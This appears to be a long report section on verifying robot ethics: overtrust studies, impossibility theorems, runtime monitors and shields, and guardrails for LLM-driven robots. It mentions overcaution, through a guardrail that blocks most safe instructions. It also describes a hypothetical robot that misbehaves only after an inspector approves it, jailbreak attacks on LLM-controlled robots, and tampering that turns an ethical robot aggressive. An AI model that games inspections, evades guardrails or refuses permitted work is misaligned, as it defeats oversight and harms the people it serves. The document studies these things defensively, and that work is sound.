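Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment with 42 volunteers, most of them students. A hidden researcher steered a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which led each volunteer to a meeting room. Sometimes it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. In several other cases it stopped, and an experimenter said it had broken down. Artificial smoke then filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot directed them to an exit at the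 back of the building, although they had come in through a doorway marked with exit signs.

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports that all 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, even though half had watched it perform poorly minutes before. People began to question it only in trials where it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

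The result surprised the researchers, because participants in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency had not trusted a robot that made mistakes. A model based on those simulations would have predicted that a faulty robot would lose followers, but in the main experiment it lost none. The experiment is good evidence that people's judgement is an unreliable backup, but it gives only a rough probability. If all thirteen people who had seen the robot perform poorly followed it, the true share who would refuse could still be as high as about 20%.

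Other experiments give very different figures. Wagner's *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* cites one in which a robot got only about 12% of evacuees to follow its guidance. Wagner, who also worked on the Georgia Tech study, argues that people behave differently in emergencies and that researchers cannot assume laboratory results will carry over. He therefore wants experiments in real buildings, with robots that operate as they would in an emergency. This would help, although nobody can ethically expose volunteers to a real fire.

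How people respond to a robot also depends on its design. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues found in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2020) that people in a simulated emergency were more likely to follow a robot against the movement of a crowd if it explained its directions. An engineer who adds an explanation therefore has to estimate again how likely people are to follow the robot, even if its route stays the same. The explanation may also make people more likely to follow a robot that is wrong.

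Cucco, Fisher and colleagues, in *Towards Robots for Social Engagement*, review further evidence that people's trust in a robot depends on more than its reliability. Errors can reduce trust, but occasional errors can also make a humanoid robot seem more human and likeable. People's willingness to follow the robot's instructions also depends on what it asks them to do. A probability of compliance measured for one request may therefore be wrong for another.

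### An assistant at home and a colleague at the workbench

Even if engineers could predict people perfectly, they would still have to specify what it means to treat them well. Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out that a robot should look safe as well as be safe, so it may have to keep farther from people than physical safety requires. A robot that shares control with a person also needs some measure of whether that person can do the task and how tired they are. If a robot stands too close to someone, it may not matter much, but if it drops an object they are carrying together, it could damage the working relationship for a long time. Kress-Gazit and colleagues therefore call for specifications that rank social failures, so that a robot that cannot avoid all of them can choose a minor one.

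Studies of real assistants have used much simpler specifications. Cucco and colleagues describe a model of the domestic robot Care-O-bot and its home environment in Brahms, a language for describing several interacting agents. They translated it into the input language of an existing model checker and examined the robot's decisions. Such a model represents a resident as a list of possible actions and sensor readings. The checker can try these in every order the model allows, which covers a forgetful or erratic resident quite well, but it cannot add an action that nobody listed.

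Farrell and colleagues report that Care-O-bot's residents could also use an interface to build new behaviours from existing ones, and that the researchers developed checks for these. This is a sensible way to handle variation among people, since residents can adapt the robot to themselves instead of having to match the designers' idea of a user. But a resident's needs may change after they create a behaviour, and the check will not detect that.

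In Webster and colleagues' study of the table-leg handover, the specification treats a person as ready when their gaze, hand position and hand pressure are all correct. This is reasonable because engineers can measure all three and test them with volunteers. But it assumes that a ready person looks at the right place. After a few hundred handovers, a worker might reach for the leg without looking, as people often do with familiar tools. The robot would then keep holding the leg, which is safe but unhelpful, and the factory might be tempted to remove the gaze check. Without that check, the robot would also release the leg to a worker who reaches out while distracted.

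As of June 2026, Farrell and colleagues still list extending this approach beyond narrowly defined collaborative tasks as an open problem. They suggest using probabilistic model checking to handle uncertainty in how people and systems interact. This is useful when engineers have good data on the people involved, but for a new robot in a new setting, engineers usually have to choose the probabilities before anyone has used it.

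Some properties need only a simple model of a person. For example, Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe driver assistance systems that measure where a driver is looking and suggest a break if the driver stares or their eyes stop moving. These signs of sleepiness are much the same in everyone, so one model can serve many drivers. Engineers can prove that the system suggests a break whenever it detects the signs, but not that the driver will take one.

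## Are some ethical guarantees mathematically impossible?

Some very general guarantees are impossible. No procedure can correctly determine, for every possible robot program, whether the robot will behave ethically. Theorems of this kind do not rule out guaranteeing a robot's ethical behaviour, though some researchers conclude that they do. An engineer usually needs a proof about only one program, and can write that program with the proof in mind.

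### Rice's theorem and robots

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no algorithm solves the halting problem, which asks whether a given program, run on a given input, eventually stops. Suppose a program H always answered this correctly. Somebody could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. D runs forever if H's answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". When D is given its own text, H's answer about D is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

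Rice's theorem, published by Henry Rice in 1953, extends this to almost everything one might want to know about a program's results. Take any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property. (Properties of the text itself, such as its length, are easy to check.)

The theorem does not directly cover robots, even though "always behaves ethically" sounds like a property of this kind. It is about programs that receive an input and then either stop with a result or run forever. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021), in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, point out that a robot keeps receiving new inputs and always produces an action in finite time, so they needed a separate proof. Their proof starts with a robot that always behaves ethically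 and makes it also execute 100 steps of another program, P, in every cycle. If P ever stops, the robot switches to unethical behaviour. The robot still acts promptly in each cycle, but it stays ethical forever only if P never stops. A procedure that could judge whether every such robot stays ethical would therefore solve the halting problem.

This robot needs unlimited memory, because P may use more and more of it. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, prove a closer analogue of Rice's theorem, in which the robot can also leave the calculation to a remote computer. Their theorem excludes duties that a robot would break by standing idle forever but could fulfil by doing something first and standing idle afterwards, such as "Deliver the medicine at least once". But the same trick works for that duty, with a robot that delivers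 the medicine only if P stops.

A robot with a fixed amount of memory and no outside help has a finite number of states, so a checker could in principle go through them all. But a single kilobyte of memory can have 2⁸¹⁹² different contents, a number with 2,467 digits.

### The engineer and the railway switch

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, describe four variants of the trolley problem. In the first, both options hurt somebody. In the next two, the right option depends on something nobody at the scene can know, such as whether a saboteur is about to change her mind. The fourth incorporates the halting problem, so a computer cannot always find the right option even though all the information is available.

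In this last variant, the saboteur seems to have reformed. She has written the control software for a railway switch and hands over the complete source code. A robot must keep her in custody if any input would make the software send a train towards people working on a closed track. Otherwise, it must release her and let her install the software.

Suppose the software receives a signal of length n, runs the first n steps of a program P, and sends the train towards the workers if P has stopped by then. The software always finishes quickly, but a dangerous signal exists if and only if P eventually stops. A robot that always made the right choice would therefore solve the halting problem. The robot could try longer and longer signals and would eventually find a dangerous one if any existed. If none existed, it might search forever while an innocent engineer remained in custody.

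The mathematics is correct, but whether the robot acts ethically in the story depends on a fact it may be unable to find out. People usually judge a guard by what the guard could reasonably find out. A sensible guard might release the engineer and refuse to install her software, but the story excludes that option. Englert and colleagues acknowledge that such cases may be rare and artificial.

### A robot that does the opposite

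Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's main proof concerns messages between robots. It applies even to robots with limited memory and doesn't use the halting problem. Suppose one robot faces a choice like the trolley problem, in which going left is ethical and going right is not. A second robot can send it the ethical message "go left" or the unethical message "go right".

Now suppose an inspector has a module that always determines correctly, with a "yes" or a "no", whether the message will be ethical. Its inputs are the sender's program, the receiver's program and internal state, and the situation. It does not need the sender's internal state, because van Leeuwen and Wiedermann assume that in certain exceptional situations, including this one, the message depends only on the receiver and its situation.

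One can then build a robot, A, that does the following when it is about to send a message to a robot B in this situation:

1. It reads B's program, provided that this is no longer than A's own.
2. It asks the module whether a robot with B's program would send an ethical message to this robot.
3. If the answer is "yes", it sends "go right". If the answer is "no", it sends "go left".

Nothing goes wrong until A meets a copy of itself. B's program is then the same as A's, so in step 2 A is asking about the message that it is itself about to send:

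| Module's answer about A | Message A sends | Is the message ethical? | Is the module right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | "go right" | no | no |
| no | "go left" | yes | no |

The module is wrong in both cases, so no module can always be right. If the module predicted A's behaviour by simulating A, the simulated A would call the module too, which would start another simulation, and so on without end. But the proof does not depend on how the module works, so it would apply even to a module that no computer could run, as long as A could call it.

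### Ways out of the proof

Each assumption in this proof suggests an escape, and some escapes are much more useful than others:

| Assumption | Escape | Does it help? |
|---|---|---|
| Robots can read each other's programs and states | keep them private | hardly |
| Robots can call the module | keep the module on the inspector's own computer | yes, for robots too small to run a copy |
| The module is deterministic | let its answers vary at random | hardly |
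| The module never answers "don't know" | allow this answer, and refuse approval when it occurs | yes |
| Both messages are possible | build robots that cannot send "go right" | yes, if the bad messages can be listed |
| A counts as a valid robot program | refuse to license programs like A | yes |

Keeping programs private helps little, because a program can contain a copy of its own text. A could query the module about a message from itself to a copy of itself in some fixed state, then send everyone the opposite of what the answer implies. The module would be wrong about that case even though A had not read anyone else's program.

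Randomness doesn't rescue the module either. Suppose that it answers "yes" about A with probability p, and that A and the inspector each receive an independent answer. The inspector's answer is right only if A received the opposite one, which happens with probability

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This is never more than one half, so the inspector might as well toss a coin.

Allowing "don't know" is much better. The module can give this answer about A without being wrong, whatever A then sends, and the inspector can refuse to approve A. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann exclude this option by definition. Keeping the module away from robots also helps, because the proof requires a module that robots can use within their limited memory. An inspector's computer can have thousands of times more memory than the robots it checks.

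The results do not rule out an "ethical governor" like Arkin's, which vetoes a robot's unethical commands, although both papers present them as doing so. The module has to work out from A's program which message A will send, whereas a governor can read the message once A sends it. If the message is "go right", the governor can block it without having predicted it.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also considered an inspector who both reads a robot's program and tests the robot. They describe a robot that learns the inspector's verdict and misbehaves only if it was approved. Approving this robot is therefore a mistake. Rejecting it is also a mistake, because it then behaves well forever, but this mistake is harmless, since nobody wants a robot that behaves well only if it is rejected.

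### Possible in principle but too expensive

Many questions about robots have answers that an algorithm could find, given far more time than anyone has. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, examines this problem for several ethical theories. In the simplest case, a robot wants the best outcome and can look up the exact moral value of any plan. To choose one of n actions, it needs n look-ups. But actions can interact. Opening a window and lighting a candle may each be harmless when the other would make it dangerous, so the robot has to look up every combination. If the order of actions matters as well, it has to look up every sequence:

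| Available actions | Combinations | Sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

At a billion look-ups per second, the last entry would take about 210 years. Limiting plans to two actions solves the problem, because 20 actions then form only 400 sequences. The problem also disappears if the values of actions add up, since the robot can then consider each action separately.

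Uncertainty adds to the difficulty. A common way to represent causes and effects is a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which events affect the probability of others. Calculating an exact probability in such a network is NP-hard, so it probably takes exponential time in the worst case, and even approximating it well can be NP-hard. The calculation is easy in a simple chain, where each event affects only the next. Planning with incomplete information can be even harder. If the plan must account for consequences with no time limit, finding the best policy is undecidable, which means no algorithm can always find it.

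A robot might instead learn from labelled examples of good and bad behaviour. Stenseke gives a formula for the number of random examples that is enough when the correct rule is one of |H| candidates:

n = (1/ε) · ln(|H|/δ)

Here ε is the tolerated error rate, and δ is the probability of learning a rule whose error rate exceeds ε. With 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, an ε of 1% and a δ of 5%, about 7,200 examples are enough. However, finding a rule that fits the examples can be intractable, and the result holds only if the robot later meets the same mixture of cases as in the examples.

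Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". This is fair if "perfect" means always finding the best option in every situation, a standard that people do not meet either. But this limit is less of an obstacle to verification. For example, researchers verifying the uncrewed aircraft only had to prove that it chose the least bad of a few routes. Likewise, checking that a plan contains no forbidden action only requires examining each action once, no matter how hard it would be to find the best plan.

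### Newer impossibility results

Several papers from 2025 and 2026, of varying quality, apply such arguments to AI systems in general. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, claims five kinds of impossibility. The strongest proof shows that checking whether a system is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. A dangerous input is quick to confirm once found, but proving that none exists probably takes exponential time in the worst case. The proof turns a logical formula with m yes-or-no variables into a system that acts safely on exactly those inputs that make the formula true. The system is therefore perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2ᵐ inputs, and deciding whether it is true for all of them is a standard hard problem.

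This proof is correct, and it also applies when the tolerated error rate is below 2⁻ᵐ, which is about one in a billion for m = 30. Larger tolerances are much easier to check. If an error rate of 1% is acceptable, about 300 random trials without a failure give 95% confidence, provided the trials resemble real use.

Two of Yao's other theorems fail. According to one, robustly safe neural networks have "measure zero", so a randomly chosen network has no chance of being one. The proof assumes that a network's safety margin changes continuously with its parameters. If so, a network whose margin is above the required minimum stays above it after any small enough change to its parameters. The safe networks around it therefore have a measure greater than zero. In Yao's own experiment, which used simpler systems and a looser standard of safety, 0.372% of 50,000 random examples were safe.

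The other theorem states that for any list of alignment techniques, some system remains unsafe no matter which of them is applied. Here a technique is any algorithm that takes a system and returns a modified one. An algorithm that replaces every system with one that never does anything would therefore count as a technique, and it would make every system safe. It is useless in practice, but it refutes the theorem as stated. A version that also required the modified system to be useful might be true, but Yao does not prove one.

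Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, considers systems that rewrite their own programs. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. This is relevant to any robot that keeps learning. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a single fixed, finite system can be checked, though this may take a great deal of computation.

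A system can keep its certificate while its behaviour is still changing, although the paper also concludes that it cannot. A care robot could learn new routes and new topics of conversation for years while a fixed component, which it cannot rewrite, keeps its speed below one metre per second, and the proof about its speed would remain valid.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, lists further results. Bergsträßer and colleagues showed in 2026 that verifying even simple properties of one kind of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete, which means the problem is decidable but harder than a coNP-complete one like Yao's. Transformers are the networks behind modern language models, but this result concerns an idealised kind in which each attention step selects exactly one position in the text. Agarwal showed in the same year that checking a non-trivial alignment property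 over all inputs is NP-hard for simple feed-forward networks and undecidable for systems that can run any program. Großmann cautions that these are worst-case results and do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify.

### Nobody has to verify every program

The main reply to these theorems is that they are about procedures that must work for every program in some large class. An engineer building one care robot can avoid needing such a procedure in several ways.

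The most direct way is to write the program and its proof together. Finding a proof for someone else's program may be impossible, but checking a finished proof is a routine calculation that always ends. In the railway story, the engineer could have written software that never directs a train onto a closed track, and supplied a short proof of this. The robot would check the proof and release her. If she supplied no proof, nobody would have to install the software. The people who proved these impossibility theorems largely accept this reply. Englert and colleagues want the makers of intelligent machines to provide a specification, the software and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen likewise call for AI systems that are correct by construction.

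Designers can also restrict what a robot's program may do. The corridor robot described earlier had only four states, so all of them could be checked on paper. Gumbau Mezquita describes a 2025 proposal by Melo and colleagues to build AI systems that are finite and always halt, which makes exhaustive checking possible in principle. This removes undecidability, but checking can still take too much computation, as the kilobyte of memory shows, so the critical part of the program must also be small or have a simple structure. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, proposes safety limits that physical parts enforce whatever the software does, such as a motor too weak to push a person over. Theorems about programs do not apply to these physical limits.

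Finally, a checker can be allowed to reject some good programs. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always finishes, never approves a bad program and never rejects a good one. A checker can meet the first two requirements without the third, and people's safety does not depend on the third. Programmers already accept this tradeoff in many programming languages, which reject a program unless an automatic check confirms that it will never, say, try to multiply a number by a word. Some of the rejected programs would have worked.

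The value of this trade-off depends on what the checker rejects. A checker that rejects everything never approves a bad robot, but it is worthless. For a small ethical layer that compares a few labelled actions, designers can probably get a strict checker to approve almost anything they want. For a robot that talks to patients using a network with billions of parameters, current checkers would reject nearly every interesting claim about what it will say. Engineers can put verified limits around such a network, but only for harms they can define, which do not yet include saying something cruel.

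Yao objects that worst cases matter for highly capable systems because these systems search for the rare situations in which their rules fail. This is a good argument for proofs that cover every input. But in the hardness theorems, "worst case" means the program that is hardest to check, and a hostile environment doesn't make a simple program harder to verify. The objection is stronger when the program comes from an untrustworthy source, or from a training process that nobody fully understands, because it may then be one of the hard cases. The inspector can still refuse to approve a program without a proof, though this could exclude the most useful robots.

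### If any program could be checked

These theorems show, as testing alone would not have, that no tool can accept any robot's software and always return a correct verdict on whether the robot is ethical. Regulators who want proofs therefore have to ask for them before the robot is built, and the maker has to supply them.

Otherwise, the theorems add little to the practical limits. Nothing in them is specific to ethics. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's proof works equally well for a module that predicts whether a message will contain the letter "e", as long as robots can send messages with and without it. The proofs also assume that somebody has already defined "ethical" precisely, and many of the difficulties with real robots begin with that definition.

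A device that could instantly determine whether any robot's program satisfies any formula, kept where no robot could consult it, would save engineers a great deal of work. The researchers who verified a robot based on Asimov's laws gave up one search after a week, and the device would have finished it at once. But the designers of the ALMI home robot would still not have learned that their rule made it abandon unconscious people unless somebody had first thought to ask about them. The corridor robot would also have passed, even though its model left out crawling patients, and the device could not help a robot tell whether a nodding patient had understood the question.

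## Can checks during operation restore the guarantee?

Checks during operation can restore a guarantee if the robot's sensors detect a coming violation while a safe action is still available. They work well for rules about speed and distance, but much less well for rules about consent or distress. Their main advantage is that engineers only have to verify a small program that checks the controller's decisions, rather than the controller itself, which may be a neural network with billions of parameters.

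### Monitors, shields and enforcers

| Check | What it does | What engineers can prove without verifying the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime monitor | compares events with a rule and raises an alarm | every violation that shows up in the sensor data triggers an alarm |
| Shield | passes on a proposed action only if it is safe, and otherwise substitutes a safe one | the robot never takes an action that the model counts as unsafe |
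| Runtime enforcer | can also add, delay or replace actions | the robot receives every instruction that the rules require |

Suppose that a neural network drives the corridor robot. A shield passes the command "move" to the motors only if the light beam is clear, and otherwise sends "stand still". The network may propose anything at all, but the robot still never moves while the beam is broken, so the search through four states gives the same result as before. With S(C) for a controller C behind the shield, the claim is:

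S(C) ∥ E ⊨ φ, for every controller C

The environment model E is still in the formula, so the shield does not protect the patient who crawls under the beam.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper about AI agents, builds on two older results, which show that programs that can only watch a system and stop it enforce safety properties, and that programs that can also hold back actions and release them later can enforce more. The paper notes that enforcement is complicated for AI agents because a check may be wrong about whether its condition is true, and because some effects are irreversible. For example, a care robot can hold back a message to a patient's family while a check runs, but it cannot take the message back once it is sent.

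### Nine rules for a rehabilitation robot

The most complete ethical enforcer so far is SLEEC@run.time, which *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* presented in April 2026. It applies SLEEC rules ("when X then Y unless Z") to a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes to exercise and keep to a diet. Each patient wears a smartwatch that sends the robot data such as heart rate and glucose trends. There are nine rules:

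| Rule | Situation | Default | Exceptions, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | the patient is ready to train | greet them in their language and start | they care about privacy: also close the door; the room is too warm: ask permission to keep the door open; permission was not asked: do nothing |
| S1a | the robot asked, and the patient agrees to an open door | greet them and start | |
| S1b | the robot asked, the room is too warm and the patient does not agree | alert the nurse and close the door | |
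| S2 | the patient is not exercising during training | show the next exercise after 1 minute | too few repetitions: encourage them; already encouraged: ask for their input on the screen; physical problems from the exercise: suspend the session and alert the nurse |
| S2a | the patient complains of tiredness while exercising | encourage them | they prefer silence: do nothing |
| S3 | somebody asks for the patient's data | share the data | no consent, or an unauthorised person: refuse and explain why |
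| S4 | the patient asks for food between meals | explain why they cannot eat now | low glucose: give an approved snack and inform the nurse |
| S5 | the patient is not ready at mealtime | remind them to eat | asleep: wake them gently within 5 minutes, or else alert the nurse; in REM sleep: let them sleep and inform the nurse; at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar): alert the nurse |
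| S6 | the patient is ready at mealtime | deliver the meal | they want something outside the diet: explain the diet and deliver the meal; good training results or great distress: deliver an approved alternative |

The software has three main parts, which run in a loop. A monitor turns sensor data into conditions, such as "the room is too warm" for 26 °C or more. An enforcer passes these conditions to a server that runs the rules as an abstract state machine, a formal model that a computer can execute. The server returns the obligations that apply. An executor turns these into tasks, which the robot carries out ahead of anything it had planned. Staff can upload new rules while the robot is working, without changing the rest of its software.

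The researchers generated 750 test cases with random conditions, and the enforcer produced the expected obligation in every one. The robot received it after 76.1 milliseconds on average and 104 at most, which is fast enough for any of the nine rules. The researchers also tried 110 artificial rule sets with up to 1,200 clauses, counting each default and each exception as one. The server's processing time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. The rehabilitation robot's rule set has only 23 clauses, which the server processed in less than two milliseconds.

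However, a test program supplied the conditions directly and recorded the resulting tasks, so the perfect score does not show whether a robot could detect that a patient is distressed or in REM sleep. The researchers also demonstrated rule S2 on a real humanoid robot, but the prototype did not yet support time limits such as the one-minute rest.

The tests could not reveal faults in the rules either, because the expected answers came from the rules themselves. In the logic that the researchers use, an exception counts only if every earlier exception in the same rule also applies. For a patient at risk of hypoglycaemia who is not ready at mealtime, rule S5 therefore has these results:

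| Patient at risk of hypoglycaemia | What the robot must do |
|---|---|
| awake | remind them to eat |
| asleep, but not in REM sleep | wake them gently within 5 minutes, or else alert the nurse |
| in REM sleep | alert the nurse |

The robot has to alert the nurse at once only if the patient is in REM sleep. Similarly, under S2, the robot shows the next exercise to a patient who completes every repetition and then feels unwell. The researchers say that, for S2, the robot's ordinary software should handle severe physical problems, outside the ethical rules. That division is reasonable, but it leaves some of the most dangerous situations to software that the enforcer does not check. Rule S1 seems to contain a mistake. As printed, the robot does nothing if it has not yet asked for permission, so it would never ask, and an enforcer that follows this rule exactly would still pass every test.

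Four experts reviewed the rules in interviews and found them generally clear and correct, but suggested several changes. They disagreed about S3, which forbids the robot to share data without the patient's consent. Two thought this exception protects the patient's autonomy, while another considered it a legal requirement that does not promote autonomy. The researchers agreed with the third expert and listed the exception under privacy. The robot behaves the same either way, but the reason could matter when someone revises the rule, for example to decide whether a relative may consent for the patient. All four experts were academics in computing-related fields who had published on SLEEC rules, so the review did not show whether patients or nurses would accept the rules.

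### Detecting a broken assumption

An enforcer checks the robot's behaviour, but a monitor can also check the assumptions behind a proof. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) proposes proving the guarantee before deployment and monitoring the assumptions afterwards, because engineers cannot confirm assumptions about an environment before they know what it will be.

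Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, use a single description of the environment for both model checking and monitoring during operation. In one example, a cruise control receives four yes-or-no facts: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car has reached the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. These facts have 16 possible combinations, but only 12 remain if engineers assume that nobody presses both pedals at once, which makes model checking easier. The software might fail if a real driver presses both. They therefore translate the same assumption into a monitor that reports any such event. During testing, developers learn from the report that their assumption was wrong. In a car on the road, the report has to trigger some kind of failsafe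 system.

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, go further by deriving the monitor from the verified model and proving that the monitor is correct. Their running example is a water tank whose controller sets the inflow f at least once every ε seconds. With x for the current level and m for the maximum, the tank cannot overflow before the next decision if

f ≤ (m − x) / ε

Suppose a 100-litre tank holds 98 litres and the controller acts once a second. The monitor accepts any inflow up to 2 litres per second. If an unverified controller proposes 3, the system switches to a verified fallback, such as draining the tank.

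The monitor also compares the water level with the model's prediction. If the controller chooses 1 litre per second and the level rises by 1.4 litres in a second, water must be coming from somewhere else. The proof no longer applies, and the fallback takes over. Draining 1 litre per second is enough to offset an extra 0.4, but if somebody empties a five-litre bucket into the tank, the tank overflows before the next check. Mitsch and Platzer therefore guarantee safety only if there is a limit to how far reality can deviate from the model. Engineers can often justify such a limit for a person's walking speed, but it is hard to think of one for how quickly a patient can change her mind about being touched.

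Monitors and their tools can have faults too. Sokolsky and colleagues note that the software that delivers a program's input may change the input's format, so they add a proof that the monitor's alarms correspond to real violations of the assumption. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes a monitoring framework that its developers could not verify without a model of ROS, the widely used robot software it runs on. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) closes more of these gaps with a chain of proofs that reaches the program running on the robot, and uses a second theorem prover to check the first. The physical surroundings may still not match the model, so verified monitors check for this during operation.

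Monitoring can also help with neural networks that are too complex to verify. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a method for finding the weakest condition on a network's output that keeps the rest of the system safe. A monitor can then catch outputs that break this condition, but a wrong output can still meet it, as when a network labels a frightened patient "calm" and nothing in the label shows the error.

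### What monitoring misses

Monitors cannot detect violations of liveness properties such as "eventually call for help". Adding a four-minute deadline makes a violation detectable, but only after the patient has waited too long. An enforcer has to start the call early enough for it to connect before the deadline.

A monitor that relies on the robot's sensors misses whatever those sensors miss. SLEEC@run.time gets its conditions from the robot's perception, so if the robot does not detect that a patient has fallen, the enforcer does not either. In the corridor, a ceiling camera could detect the patient crawling under the beam, but it adds cost and reduces privacy.

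Some monitors have access to more than sensor data. *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024) proposes monitors inside the robot's decision-making program that can refer to its goals and plans. Such a monitor could flag a bad plan before the robot acts on it. But an internal monitor is less independent, since one programming error might affect both the decision and the check.

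Even if a monitor detects every problem, the robot needs a safe way to respond. A factory arm can usually just stop. Suppose a care robot is helping a patient who has fallen, and she moves in a way that the robot's model does not allow. If the robot stops, she may be left without help, and it may block the nurse's way. If it backs away, it may roll over her hand. It could call for help, but she may have asked it not to. SLEEC@run.time defines a system as "ethics enforceable" if some set of obligations always leads back to an acceptable state. The definition is useful, but somebody has to show that a particular robot meets it. The fallback needs its own proof, which relies on a model of the situation that the monitor has just found to be wrong.

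### Guardrails that use language models

The rules in these systems are fixed until somebody edits them. Several groups now use a language model to adapt general rules to whatever the robot finds around it, and combine this with a formal check. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe RoboGuard, a guardrail for robots whose plans come from a language model. Its designers give it rules such as "do not harm humans". The process has four steps:

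| Step | What happens | Is there a proof? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the robot builds a map of nearby places, objects and people | no |
| 2 | a second language model, which receives no input from users, turns the rules and the map into temporal logic | no |
| 3 | software checks the proposed plan against these formulas and replaces it if it violates them | yes |
| 4 | the robot carries out the plan | no |

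The theorem about step 3 is a typical shield result. It proves that the final plan satisfies the formulas, whatever plan the first language model proposes, but not that the formulas are the right ones.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard in simulation against deliberate attempts to make a robot cause harm. Without RoboGuard, the most effective attack made the robot carry out 92.3% of the harmful plans. RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%, or to 5.2% in the worst case, when the attacker could see how the guardrail was working. The robot still completed all its safe tasks. In trials with a real wheeled robot, none of 35 harmful requests succeeded, although with so few trials the true rate could still be about 8%.

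Ravichandran and colleagues trace the failures to step 2, where the language model had to recognise, for example, that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. When they stopped it from reasoning step by step before writing the formulas, the failure rate in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%, though the theorem about step 3 still held. They used GPT-4o, and a current model would probably write better formulas, but that would improve reliability without providing a proof. Step 1 matters too, since in one trial the map contained no people at first and RoboGuard imposed no restrictions until the robot found somebody.

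Other researchers measured much higher failure rates. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six guardrails on simulated household tasks under deliberate misuse. Harmful outcomes occurred in 47.7% of cases without a guardrail and in 23.9% with RoboGuard. The tasks differed from those in the original study, so the two results do not contradict each other, but they show that a failure rate measured in one setting is a poor predictor of the rate in another.

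The most protective guardrail, RoboSafe, reduced harmful outcomes to 5.8%. It also blocked 91% of safe instructions, and the robot completed only 11.3% of its safe tasks, compared with 64.8% without a guardrail. AgentSpec, which uses only fixed rules, blocked 3.4% of safe instructions but allowed harmful outcomes in 35.6% of cases. No guardrail in the comparison was both the most protective and the most useful, so a hospital would have to decide how many refusals it can tolerate.

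These methods seem most promising where the written rules are already precise. *LabGuard* (2026) turns laboratory rules into monitors, including one that stops a robot from mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach. That rule names the chemicals, so it needs little interpretation, provided that the bottles are labelled correctly. A monitor for "Respect the patient's dignity" would depend almost entirely on the language model's interpretation.

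### One changed line

A guardrail protects against people who misuse a robot through its instructions, but it may not help against somebody who can change the robot's software. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) showed how small such a change can be in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*. They used two small humanoid robots, an ethical robot and one standing in for a person who had to choose between two buttons, one with a reward and one with a penalty. The ethical robot had information about which button was which. It could do nothing, go to either button itself, or point to either one, and it simulated each action to predict the outcome.

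The robot scored each predicted outcome for the person (q_h) and for itself (q_e), and then chose the action with the highest overall value. Vanderelst and Winfield changed only the line of code that calculates this value:

| Robot | Overall value | If the person heads for the right button | If the person heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | q_h | does not interfere | points to the right one |
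| Competitive | q_e | goes to the right button itself | goes to the right button itself |
| Aggressive | −q_h | points to the wrong one | does nothing |

The aggressive robot needs the same knowledge of the person as the ethical one and uses the same predictions. As with the aircraft's reversed ranking, a theorem that the robot always chooses the highest-valued action would hold for all three, and a check of named scenarios would expose the change only if somebody ran it on the altered software. A separate shield that limits the robot's speed would not help, because the aggressive robot does its harm by pointing.

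The guarantee from a verified ethical layer therefore holds only if the robot is running the verified program and nobody has tampered with its rules, thresholds or inputs. Charisi and colleagues note that programs like the uncrewed aircraft's take the labels for their options from other components. Anyone who can change those labels can redirect the robot without changing the verified code.

In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), Winfield describes three risks. A dishonest manufacturer might build in unethical behaviour, users or technicians might choose harmful settings, and hackers might alter the rules of a whole fleet. He considers hacking the most serious, and thinks explicitly ethical robots are especially vulnerable because a few rules control so much of their behaviour. Two years earlier he had believed the benefits of ethical robots outweighed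 the risks, but by 2018 he was no longer sure.

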